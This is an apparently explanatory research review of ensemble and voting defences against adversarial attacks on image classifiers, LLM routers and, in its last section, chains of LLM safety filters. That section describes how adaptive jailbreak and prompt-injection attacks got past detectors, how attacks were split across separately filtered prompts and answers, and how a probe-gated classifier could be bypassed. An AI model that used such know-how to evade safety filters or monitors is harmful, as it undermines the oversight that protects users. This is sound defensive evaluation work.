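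Liao and colleagues found a much larger gap with an attack called DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools its target. The majority vote stayed above 99% accuracy when they attacked any single network, but fell to 15.7% when they attacked all 14 together. Part of the difference arises because the joint attack could change the images about twice as much. But one would also expect a gap from DeepFool's design, because a change that only just crosses one network's boundary won't necessarily cross another's.

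A stronger attack on a single member can be enough to defeat the majority vote. Liao and colleagues used a different method and still larger changes, and found that attacks on one network in the ensemble transferred well enough to cut the majority's accuracy to 16.7%. The majority's accuracy averaged 39% across attacks on each of the 14 members, and was 54% for the member least useful to an attacker. An evaluator who picks a member at random may therefore miss the one an attacker would choose.

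### Voting steps that hide the way to a successful attack

Most attacks on images follow the gradient, and a majority vote removes it. The vote count changes only when a voter crosses its threshold, so a small change to the input usually leaves the result unchanged. A search that uses only the result has no information about which direction to move in. It fails, and the defence looks strong even if a successful change is close by, an effect researchers call gradient masking.

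An attacker can avoid the problem by replacing the vote with a smoother function during the search, then testing the finished input on the real system. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence this way. Its combining step adjusts the scores from each layer, ranks them for every class and uses the third-highest, so that one or two misled layers can't decide the outcome. A long search against the complete defence left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 54%. When they searched against a version that averages the layers and tested the resulting images on the real defence, accuracy fell to 33%, which shows that the combining step had been obstructing the search more than correcting errors.

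The error-correcting ensemble obstructed the attacker's search by accident, because its program applied a series of functions to the networks' outputs that made the calculation numerically unstable. When Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues removed some of these functions during the search, accuracy fell from 57% to below 20%, then to below 5% after further refinements. They had become suspicious because the developers reported nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel by half of the brightness range. That is enough to turn any image uniform grey, so a defence that still seems accurate must be blocking the search.

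Randomness can have the same effect. Ensemble Everything Everywhere adds fresh noise each time it processes an image, so a step that helps the attacker on one run may hurt on the next. When the attack averaged over many runs, the defence's accuracy fell from 33% to 27.5%. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a similar problem with ensembles that choose a member at random for each input. If the members shared one architecture, a standard attack fooled them all without averaging. With more diverse members, the standard attack could fail and make the group look more robust than it was.

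Gradient masking matters less for the router search described earlier, which uses scores rather than gradients. But an attacker who sees only the vote's final decision has much the same difficulty, because there are no scores to guide the search. One way around this is to use a surrogate whose scores are visible.

### Voters that drown out the others

Adding up several voters' scores works only if the scores are comparable. On school mathematics problems, for example, triggers moved the matrix-factorisation router's score far more than that of similarity-weighted ranking. A search that maximised the unweighted sum would mostly raise the matrix-factorisation score and barely change the other, although each score only needs to cross its own threshold. If the neglected voters then resist the trigger, the vote appears robust because the attack was badly balanced.

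Tang and colleagues encountered this problem in their surrogate and solved it by rescaling each router's influence on the search to a common range. When the target was matrix factorisation, their trigger sent 95% of queries to the expensive model with rescaling, but only 49% without it. That router already sent about half of these queries there with no trigger, so anyone who tried only the attack without rescaling would have concluded that it was immune. The effect of rescaling varied between targets and was only five points on the fine-tuned language model.

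### Searches that stopped too early

Some evaluations simply gave the attack too little time. For the ensemble trained for diversity, the developers had run their main attacks for ten steps. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues started from the same code and lowered the robust accuracy in stages:

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
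| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts per image | 7 |
| A different kind of search on the remaining images | 5 |
| Several attempts with that search | 0 |

No new technique was needed, and the first result did not show how far the accuracy would fall. The developers had used many attacks, but several were so similar that when one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

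One way to expose a weak attack is to try it on a system known to be vulnerable. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues altered the last layer of Ensemble Everything Everywhere so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

Errors can also favour the attacker. The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug that let the attack change images by up to ten times the permitted amount, which made the defence look even weaker than it was. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. The corrected attack comes with a separate program that checks whether the finished images stay within the limit and tests them on the original defence.

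### From images to routers

None of these re-evaluations involved routers, where the attacker faces different limits. In the image experiments, the attacker has to stay within a fixed limit or keep the change invisible, so an ensemble can gain something by forcing a larger change. A customer who adds a trigger to a query does not need to hide it from human eyes and can often make it longer. The 60% or 80% extra distortion that some ensembles required would therefore be a smaller obstacle for this attacker, unless the operator also limits query length or screens queries for unusual text.

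However, an attacker can adjust thousands of values in an image in tiny steps, but only a few dozen tokens in a short trigger, so it may be harder to find a string that misleads several voters than an image that does. The low success rate on P2L shows that a trigger optimised against a group can fail against a single router, and a vote among several such routers might resist the attack. The group trigger's results on the other routers make such resistance look unlikely for voters drawn from today's open-source designs, but only a joint attack on an actual vote could settle the question.

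## Can the voters be made different enough?

Training can make image classifiers so different that an attack made on one rarely fools another. This protects a voting group against attackers who build their attack on one voter or on a substitute model, but much less against attackers who can optimise against all the members. When each voter was already hard to fool, a majority vote added only two to four percentage points of accuracy against these stronger attackers.

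### Three kinds of difference

Voters can differ in design, in the ordinary inputs they get wrong, and in how they respond to an attack. Suppose three voters each vote on the same 100 queries, and each gets ten wrong when there is no attack. An attacker then adds a trigger that causes any voter it fools to get all 100 wrong.

| How the three voters differ | Mistakes without an attack | Majority wrong without the trigger | Voters the trigger fools | Majority wrong with the trigger |
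|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in design | The same 10 queries | 10 | All three | 100 |
| Only in ordinary mistakes | 10 separate queries each | 0 | All three | 100 |
| Only in response to the trigger | The same 10 queries | 10 | One | 10 |

The voters with separate mistakes look best on ordinary queries because the majority corrects every error, but the trigger defeats them completely. Only the last group withstands the attack, although voting gives it no benefit on ordinary queries.

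Voters that differ in design or in their ordinary mistakes are useful only if they also respond differently to triggers. The four RouteLLM routers have different designs and still fell to the same triggers. Training the same design again from a different random start changes even less. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 this way, and about 90% of the attacks made on one copy also fooled another.

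There is some disagreement about whether ordinary mistakes are a useful guide to diversity. Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, choose ensemble members that disagree strongly on inputs they get wrong, and argue that such members also tend to have very different gradients. If so, measuring disagreement would be an easy first test of diversity. But the eleven attacks they describe target the single model that the ensemble protects, so resistance to them would not show that the ensemble can withstand an attack on all its members at once.

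### Penalising gradients that point the same way

Attacks transfer more easily between voters whose gradients are aligned, so developers can penalise alignment during training. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, did this with groups of five image classifiers. If gₐ and g_b are the gradients of two voters' losses for the same image, the penalty is

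GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)), summed over every pair of voters,

where the cosine is the gradient alignment R from the earlier formula. Training then minimises

average classification loss of the voters + λ · GAL.

The classification loss keeps the voters accurate, and λ (0.5 in the experiments) sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for diversity.

The exponential gives extra weight to the most closely aligned pair. With three voters, pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0 and 0 produce a penalty of 1.50, while three cosines of 0.3 produce 1.40, although both sets add up to 0.9. This suits a majority vote, because an attacker needs only one well-aligned pair to win two of the three votes.

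Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the groups only against transferred attacks. Their attacker knew the training data and the network designs but not the trained parameters, and used a separately trained group of five networks as the surrogate. The table gives percentage accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, first with ordinary training and then with the penalty. The attack figures are for the most damaging of five methods. The largest permitted change to each pixel is given as a share of the brightness range.

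| Group of five networks | No attack | Changes up to 3% | Changes up to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 89 → 84 | 9 → 50 | 3 → 12 |
| Small convolutional networks | 85 → 82 | 9 → 35 | 3 → 6 |
| Mixed designs | 90 → 88 | 11 → 42 | 3 → 7 |

The penalty helped a great deal against small changes but little against large ones. Mixing designs without the penalty hardly helped. The mixed group kept 11% accuracy, compared with 9% for five networks of one design. However, the attacker's surrogate contained the same mixture, so this was a hard test for the mixed group.

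An attacker with copies of the voters can get around even a perfect penalty. By the same argument as for three voters, the ten pairwise cosines between five voters' gradients must sum to at least −2.5, so they average at least −0.25. If every cosine is −0.25 and the gradients have equal length, the five gradients sum to zero. An attack that follows their average then has no direction to move in, so the group appears immune.

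But the attacker needs only three of the five votes. A step along the sum of any three voters' gradients raises each of those voters' losses by about 41% as much as a direct attack of the same size on that voter would. Under the linear approximation used earlier, the attacker can therefore win the vote with a change about 2.4 times as large as a direct attack on one voter needs.

### Keeping the slope from changing quickly

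A gradient gives the slope at only one point. If the slope changes quickly nearby, an attack can still transfer between voters whose gradients are perpendicular at the original input. *TRS* (2021) therefore encourages both diverse gradients and smooth models.

Smoothness matters because of a standard limit on how fast a function can rise. If a voter's gradient g changes by at most β per unit of distance, a change δ to the input raises its loss by at most

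g · δ + β‖δ‖² / 2.

Suppose an attacker makes a change δ of length 1 that is perpendicular to another voter's gradient g, so that g · δ = 0. Suppose also that this voter's loss must rise by 1 point before it makes a mistake. If β = 4, the loss could rise by as much as 2 points and the attack could transfer, but if β = 1, the loss can rise by at most half a point, so the voter is safe from this attack.

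The training loss in TRS is

(1/N) Σ L_CE(Fᵢ) + (2 / (N(N − 1))) Σ L_TRS(Fᵢ, Fⱼ),

where L_CE is the classification loss of one network, L_TRS is the penalty for a pair, and the second sum covers every pair. The factor in front of that sum turns it into an average. In a group of five, each pair therefore supplies a tenth of the total weight, whereas the exponential in the penalty of Kariyappa and Qureshi emphasises the worst pair.

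### Teaching each voter to resist what fools the others

Gradients measure what voters have in common only indirectly. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) directly targets the fragile features that classifiers share.

Suppose the method takes two training photographs, one of a ship and one of a dog. It changes the dog photograph slightly until a chosen layer of voter A responds almost as it does to the ship. A person still sees a dog, but voter A now tends to classify the picture as a ship, because it contains the fragile features that voter A associates with ships. The method then trains voters B and C to label this picture "dog", so they learn not to rely on those features, though they may rely on other fragile ones. The method repeats this for each voter in turn, so each learns to resist the features that mislead the others.

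Voter i minimises

Σ Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, yₛ), summed over all other voters j,

where x′ⱼ is the picture altered to mislead voter j, yₛ is its true label ("dog" in the example) and Lᵢ is voter i's classification loss. There is no separate term for ordinary pictures, because the altered ones are close enough to them to keep the voter accurate.

Yang and colleagues compared their own method of training a group of three ResNet-20 networks with two others, the gradient penalty and ADP. ADP trains the networks to distribute their probabilities differently among the wrong classes. It is the "ensemble diversity" defence whose accuracy later fell to zero under adaptive attack. The middle column gives the share of successful attacks on one network that also fooled another.

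| Training method | Attacks that transferred | How often an attack made on one voter would win a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 60–70% | At least 60% |
| Gradient penalty | Over 80% between two of the three | Over 80%, if made on either of those two |
| DVERGE | 3–6% | At most 12% |

The last column is a calculation, because Yang and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities instead of taking a vote. An attack that has already fooled one voter wins the vote if it also fools either of the other two. With DVERGE, this happens on at most 12% of images (6% + 6%). With the gradient penalty, one closely matched pair is enough for the attack to win, even if the third voter resists. The penalty gives extra weight to the worst pair, but that did not prevent the problem here.

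Yang and colleagues also tested the whole group with attacks built against ordinary ensembles. They made 30 altered versions of each picture and counted the group as correct only if it labelled all 30 correctly. DVERGE did better than the other methods, and adding networks improved its accuracy further.

It also did better against attackers with full knowledge of the group, but Yang and colleagues describe its accuracy against them as "still quite low". They expected this, because their method makes the networks' weaknesses different but doesn't remove those weaknesses.

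Adversarial training aims to remove the weaknesses themselves by repeatedly attacking the classifier as it trains and teaching it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. Yang and colleagues found that adding DVERGE to adversarial training made the group more accurate on ordinary pictures and transferred attacks, but less accurate against a fully informed attacker making larger changes. They suggest that a network has limited capacity, so learning varied fragile features leaves less room for robust ones.

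### A vision transformer and a convolutional network

Developers can also combine existing models that respond differently. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and learns how they relate, while a convolutional network scans the image for local patterns. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks often failed to transfer between the two types, although both had learned from the same images.

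On CIFAR-10, attacks made on a large convolutional network called BiT fooled a large vision transformer 14% of the time, while attacks made on the transformer fooled BiT 45% of the time. An attacker would therefore do better to use the transformer as the surrogate.

These rates allow a rough estimate for a vote of three that also includes ResNet-164, an older convolutional network. The estimate assumes that an attack always fools the network it was made on. The ranges cover every possible overlap between the failures of the other two.

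| Attack made on | Success on the other two networks | Success against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | BiT 45%, ResNet-164 15% | 45–60% |
| BiT | Vision transformer 14%, ResNet-164 9% | 14–23% |
| ResNet-164 | Vision transformer 5%, BiT 11% | 11–16% |

By comparison, an attack made on the same vision transformer fooled two other vision transformers 56% and 78% of the time, so it would defeat a majority vote among the three on at least 78% of images. Design can therefore matter a great deal. Mixing designs did little in Kariyappa and Qureshi's experiment, but their mixture contained only convolutional networks.

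Mahmood and colleagues' defence chose at random between two models, the transformer and BiT, for each image. They ruled out majority voting without testing it, because an attacker does not have to fool every voter. They also ruled out requiring all voters to agree, because that rule tends to reject many ordinary images.

Low transfer between the two networks made the defence look safer than it was. On ImageNet, a larger photo dataset, attacks built against the transformer always fooled it and fooled BiT 26% of the time, which suggests an average success rate of about 63% across the two networks. Mahmood and colleagues then attacked both networks together, combining their gradients and giving extra weight to the parts of the image that the transformer attends to. The success rate rose to 87% in the paper's detailed results, or 92% in its text. The joint attack succeeded 74% of the time on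 CIFAR-10 and 84% on CIFAR-100.

The joint attack needed careful balancing. When both networks' gradients had equal weight on CIFAR-10, BiT labelled only 0.1% of the attacked images correctly, but the transformer still got 95% right, so the attack's average success rate was 52.5%. Mahmood and colleagues had to give the transformer's gradient about 5,000 times the weight of BiT's before both networks failed on roughly three quarters of the images.

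Even a stricter combining rule, one that required the attacker to fool both networks, would have failed on at least 48% of images in their tests, assuming any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. The balanced attack fooled the transformer on 72.7% of images and BiT on 75.3%, so it must have fooled both on at least that share.

Against black-box attackers, the random pair did much better than a single network. One attack, RayS, could query the defence up to 10,000 times per image but received only the predicted label each time. Mahmood and colleagues report that the pair raised accuracy under this attack by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. But random choice may explain part of the gain, because RayS can receive different labels for the same image. A majority vote with fixed members would not disrupt the search in this way.

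The other black-box attack is a better guide to the effect of diversity because it relies on transfer. The attacker had all the training images, queried the defence for their labels, and trained a smaller vision transformer on the results as a surrogate. The defence kept 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 26.2 points more than a single network. However, the attacker used only one surrogate. An attacker who suspected that the defence contained both types of network could train one of each and attack them together.

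### Choosing voters by measured transfer

Ravikumar and colleagues tested a majority vote. They measured how often attacks transferred between each pair of candidate networks, averaged the rates for the two directions, and chose voters from the pairs with the lowest averages.

The most useful way tested to make the networks differ was to reduce the detail in their input. A network that received only one or two bits per colour channel was much harder to fool with attacks made on a full-precision network. A group of one full-precision, one one-bit and one two-bit network resisted a joint attack better than any of its members alone. With pixel changes of up to 1% of the brightness range, the group was 1.30 times as accurate as the one-bit network, 1.36 times as accurate as the two-bit network and 8.43 times as accurate as the full-precision one.

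The same figures imply that the one-bit network alone was about 6.5 times as accurate under attack as the full-precision network. Most of the improvement over an ordinary classifier therefore came from using a more resistant model, and the vote added a smaller gain. The limit on the size of the changes was also only a third of the usual one for these images, so the result is weak evidence about larger changes.

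Ravikumar and colleagues did try to attack the group properly. To stop one network from dominating the search, they averaged only the signs of the networks' gradients at each pixel. This multiplied the attack's success rate by up to 1.56. They then used the stronger attack to test their own defence.

### Voting among hardened models

The clearest evidence that a vote can help against an informed attacker comes from Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*. They hardened every voter with adversarial training before combining them. Their seven candidates used different versions of that training, each with its own objective or procedure. The voters in the table are:

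- PGD, the standard version of adversarial training
- TRADES and MART, two versions with different training objectives
- TRADES-AWP and TRADES+SAT, which modify TRADES
- PGD+HE, which modifies PGD.

The figures give accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, with changes of about 3% of the brightness range.

| Three voters | Each voter alone | Majority vote | Gain over the best voter |
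|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, TRADES, TRADES | 54.1 each | 54.9 | 0.8 |
| TRADES, TRADES, PGD | 54.1, 54.1, 46.9 | 56.0 | 1.9 |
| PGD, MART, TRADES | 46.9, 54.9, 54.1 | 57.3 | 2.5 |
| PGD, TRADES+SAT, PGD+HE | 46.9, 54.7, 54.6 | 59.2 | 4.5 |
| PGD, TRADES-AWP, PGD+HE | 46.9, 57.6, 54.6 | 59.8 | 2.2 |

Training the same version three times helped very little. Replacing one of three TRADES voters with PGD improved the vote, even though PGD was seven points weaker on its own. The best group also included PGD. This is consistent with another measurement, in which Devvrit and colleagues attacked models separately and compared the directions of the resulting changes. The average cosine similarity was 0.49 between two TRADES models and 0.20 between TRADES and PGD.

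Voting improved accuracy even though each of these voters fails about half the time. If PGD, MART and TRADES failed independently at their individual rates, the formula for three unequal voters would give the majority an accuracy of 53.0%, less than MART alone. The majority's measured accuracy was 57.3%.

The formula does not quite apply, because each individual rate comes from an attack made for that voter, and to win the vote an attacker has to find one change that fools two voters. Two voters may be vulnerable on the same image but to different changes, or they can be vulnerable on different images. The published rates do not separate these effects.

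Voting also did better than adding up the models' scores. When Devvrit and colleagues summed the scores of PGD, MART and TRADES, accuracy under attack was only 51.9%. On the attacked images, TRADES and MART were still right about two thirds of the time, but PGD was often wrong with enough confidence to outweigh both of them. Voting prevents this because each model gets only one vote, however extreme its score.

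The apparent benefit of diversity depended heavily on the strength of the attack. One attack replaced the vote with the sum of the voters' scores, a method that had worked against the earlier voting defence EMPIR. Against this attack, the group of PGD, MART and TRADES voters kept 65.2% accuracy, 6.4 points more than three TRADES voters. A better attack concentrates at each step on the least confident of the voters that are still correct. It cut the group's accuracy to 57.3% and its lead to 2.4 points, so well over half of the apparent benefit came from the first attack's weakness against a mixed group.

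Devvrit and colleagues designed that stronger attack themselves and tried several others, including attacks on every pair of voters in a group of three. A black-box search, which uses no gradients, did less damage than their best attack, so there was no obvious sign that the voting step was hiding successful attacks. But the remaining gain is small enough that a better attack could reduce it substantially.

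They also found a faster way to choose voters. Testing every possible group with a full attack takes too long when there are many candidates, so they attacked each model separately and counted how often the majority of each possible group labelled the resulting images correctly. Among the 35 groups of three, the group that did best under full attack always ranked in the top three by this count. But overall, the count agreed only moderately with the results of full attacks (a rank correlation of about 0.5), so it is more useful for shortlisting groups than for estimating how safe a group is.

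### Different voters or stronger voters

Much of the research on diversity aims to stop attackers who cannot model the group. DVERGE and the transformer-and-convolution pair do this well, but they become much weaker when the attacker can use all the members' gradients. The hardened voters of Devvrit and colleagues suggest that diversity can also help against stronger attackers, but only after another method has made the voters hard to fool.

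Hardening the networks appears to help much more than voting. The ordinary networks that Mahmood and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had 0% accuracy under the strongest direct attacks. Hardening brought the best of PGD, MART and TRADES to 54.9% under a nearly identical limit, and the vote added another 2.5 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different networks and attacks, but a difference this large is unlikely to be an accident. Hardening also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

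A router's protection may not last long if it depends on the attacker's ignorance, as *Route to Rome Attack* showed. Voters that differ from one another could still make an attack harder or stop attackers who reuse triggers from elsewhere. An operator who expects a determined attacker would probably gain more by first making each router less responsive to triggers.

All these experiments used images and date from 2019 to 2021, so the numbers do not carry over to routers. Some of the methods would also need changing. For example, the gradient penalty requires directly comparable gradients, and those of two routers may not be.

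The idea behind DVERGE would be easier to adapt. An operator could make triggers for each router, attach them to ordinary queries, and train the other routers to keep their original decisions. Hardening would use similar data, but each router would also train on the triggers made for it. Either approach could reduce accuracy if it taught a router to ignore signs, such as specialised terms, that help it recognise hard queries.

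## Do several safety filters stop what one lets through?

If any filter in a chain can block an input, an attacker has to get past all of them and still receive a useful answer. The chain stops at least as many attacks as its best filter, which a majority vote cannot guarantee. But filters that read the same text often share weaknesses, and attackers have beaten combinations of filters by adapting to them. Combining a filter that reads the text with one that reads the language model's internal activity looks more promising, but most of the evidence comes from the company that built the system.

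### How a chain of filters differs from a vote

*SoK*, a survey of safety filters by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), distinguishes filters that check the prompt before the model sees it, filters that use the model's internal state while it works, and filters that check the answer before the user receives it.

Suppose an attack gets past filter i with probability aᵢ. If the n filters fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ. Whether or not they are independent,

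max(0, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance of passing the whole chain ≤ the smallest aᵢ.

The upper limit holds because anything that passes the chain has also passed its strictest filter. The table compares a chain of three equally good filters with a majority vote of the same three.

| Chance of passing one filter | Chain, independent | Vote, independent | Chain, worst case | Vote, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
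| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.648 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.972 | 0.9 | 1 |

The chain is better in every row, but it also raises more false alarms, since each filter adds its own. If the operator relaxes the thresholds to reduce them, the chain may be less strict than its best filter was alone.

The language model's own refusals act as another filter. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the model Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 23.7% of jailbreak attempts, averaged over nine kinds of attack. GuardReasoner, a filter that reasons step by step before judging a prompt, let 28.0% through. If the two failed independently, 6.6% of the attacks would get past both, but the measured rate was 13.5%.

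The gap arises because the same kinds of attack tend to beat both the filter and the model. X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over a conversation, got past GuardReasoner 96% of the time and succeeded against the unfiltered model 91% of the time. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack, then averaging the products, gives 12.4%, close to the measured figure. A chain may therefore work well on average but offer almost no protection against one kind of attack.

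An attacker also needs a useful answer, and disguising a request can make the answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by applying two disguises, of a type that had evaded Anthropic's filters, to difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. Guessing among the four options would be expected to score 25%. Because the loss varied so much, they expect attackers to find disguises that do less damage.

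### What happened when attackers adapted to the detectors

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of current detectors against determined attackers. It tested four products that look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email. Three (Protect AI, PIGuard and Meta's PromptGuard) are versions of BERT fine-tuned on ordinary prompts and known attacks. Google has not published the design of the fourth, Model Armor.

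The team used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging and travel tasks. They compared a fixed, well-known attack with an automated search that received the detector's decision and confidence score after each attempt. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. All figures are percentages except the number of attempts, which is the median over successful searches.

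| Detector | Success of the known attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Attempts before success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. The attacker also needed more attempts to get past the detectors, but only a few dozen more.

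The choice of agent also mattered. With GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a detector, 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues believe that a longer search would have raised these rates. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios covering several kinds of defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

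Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks worked "even when multiple guardrails are combined". They don't name the combinations or give success rates, so it is unclear how much the extra filters helped. A chain that included PIGuard must have been at least as hard to pass as PIGuard alone. But three of the detectors are built in much the same way, so an attack that passes one is probably more likely to pass the others. The finding is consistent with the earlier failure of three combined image detectors. A red-teaming study of layered safeguards, presented at AAAI 2026, likewise found that attackers could get through several layers.

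Despite these results, Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Their own figures support this better for some products than for others. PIGuard stopped the known attack completely and Protect AI halved its success rate, but PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly affected it. Operators therefore can't assume that a detector will stop even simple attacks, and need to test it against them before adding it to a chain.

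### Three small networks that average their scores

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for combining filters that read the same text. Its detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks consists of three small neural networks with about 47 million parameters in total. One rarely raises false alarms, another catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and the third tries to identify the type of attack. The detector averages their probabilities and blocks the input if the average crosses a threshold. This differs from both a chain and a vote because one confident network can outweigh the other two, towards either blocking or allowing the input.

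Neves and colleagues compared single networks with the ensemble on 50 of their own test items and 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark they had kept separate. The scores are F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Own test (50 items) | Separate test (200 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Network with few false alarms | 0.872 | 0.667 |
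| Network that catches more attacks | 0.809 | not reported |
| All three, earlier version | 0.872 | 0.674 |
| All three, final version | 0.923 | 0.714 |

On Neves and colleagues' own test, the final version scored about 0.05 higher than the best single network. The earlier version did no better than that network, although they describe both versions as the same three networks with the same averaging rule and threshold, and they do not explain the difference. The test is small, and a language model wrote its items, so some may resemble attacks in the training data. Raising the final version's threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased its score from 0.77 to 0.92, a much larger gain than combining the networks produced.

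The separate test is more informative, and its results are weaker. GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones. If about half of the prompts were harmful, as these figures imply, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.667, the same as the best single network. The ensemble scored only slightly higher, and its threshold was chosen on the same 200 prompts, which gave it an advantage.

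The evidence for combining the networks is stronger on a measure that does not depend on the threshold. If one harmful and one harmless prompt are drawn at random, the ensemble scores the harmful one higher 74.7% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the single network. Combining the networks therefore seems to have helped, but the ensemble was still far from accurate enough to block prompts automatically. Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model, caught 87% of the harmful prompts with 19% false alarms, though GuardNet is much faster, taking about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

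Neves and colleagues, who work for the company that develops GuardNet, did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. They argue that its networks are less exposed to prompt injection because they classify text rather than follow instructions. That rules out one kind of attack, but Nasr and colleagues defeated BERT-based detectors, which don't follow instructions either.

### When each filter sees only half of the conversation

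Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers were a chain of two filters, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. Anthropic generated their training examples from a written list of rules, the "constitution" in the name. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of harmless queries rose by 0.38 percentage points.

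One filter read only the prompt and the other read only the answer. Attackers found prompts and answers that each looked harmless alone but were clearly dangerous together. Neither filter saw the whole exchange, so letting either one block it did not help.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with one "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then rereads it with the answer as the answer grows. They offered people rewards for breaking each system and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities found. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table also includes two later systems, which first select suspicious exchanges with a screen that takes little compute.

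| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

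The single exchange classifier had half the vulnerability rate of the two separate filters, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. At the two filters' rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

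Four attacks on the separate filters got the model to answer all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. This also suggests that the two filters together are weaker than a single filter given the same information, although the single filter needed about 50% more computation.

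### Text classifiers combined with probes

The newest of the four systems adds a different source of evidence. As a language model reads and writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A probe is a simple formula that estimates from these numbers whether the exchange is harmful:

probability of harm = σ(w · x + b),

where x contains the activations from every layer, w and b are values learned in training, and σ turns any number into a probability. Because the model has already calculated the activations, the probe costs almost nothing to run.

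Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain dangerous information, none of whom had contributed to the training data. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a small text classifier and an even smaller one, and combined each pair with a weighted average of the raw scores. To make the comparison fair, they set every threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

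Alone, the probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, almost as few as the larger text classifier. Combining the probe with the larger classifier did substantially better than either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The scores of the probe and the larger classifier were also less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. This is consistent with the probe detecting some attacks that the text classifiers miss, even though all three learned from the same kind of data.

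However, part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. The probe was more accurate than the smallest classifier, so it was a better partner whatever evidence it used. The team also chose the weights that worked best on the test data, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier. Finally, they used a fixed collection of attacks. If the attacks were designed to get past text classifiers, they would favour the probe, which nobody had yet tried to fool.

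The finished system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe twice. The probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the text classifier. For those, the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

and blocks the exchange if the result crosses a threshold.

This differs from a chain in which either filter may block. Suppose the threshold is 0, the probe gives a score of 3, which suggests harm, and the classifier gives −4. The final score is −0.15 and the exchange continues, whereas in a chain the probe would have blocked it. The system also runs the text classifier only if the probe flags the exchange, so an attacker who can keep the probe's score low enough does not need to get past the classifier. The operator accepts this weakness in return for fewer refusals and about a fortieth of the computation that the single exchange classifier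 needs.

In about 1,700 hours of attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that got all eight questions answered in enough detail. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the probe made the system safer, because at the rate measured for two exchange classifiers in sequence, the same amount of testing would produce fewer than two vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The 7,000 exchanges are therefore better evidence than the live test that combining filters helps.

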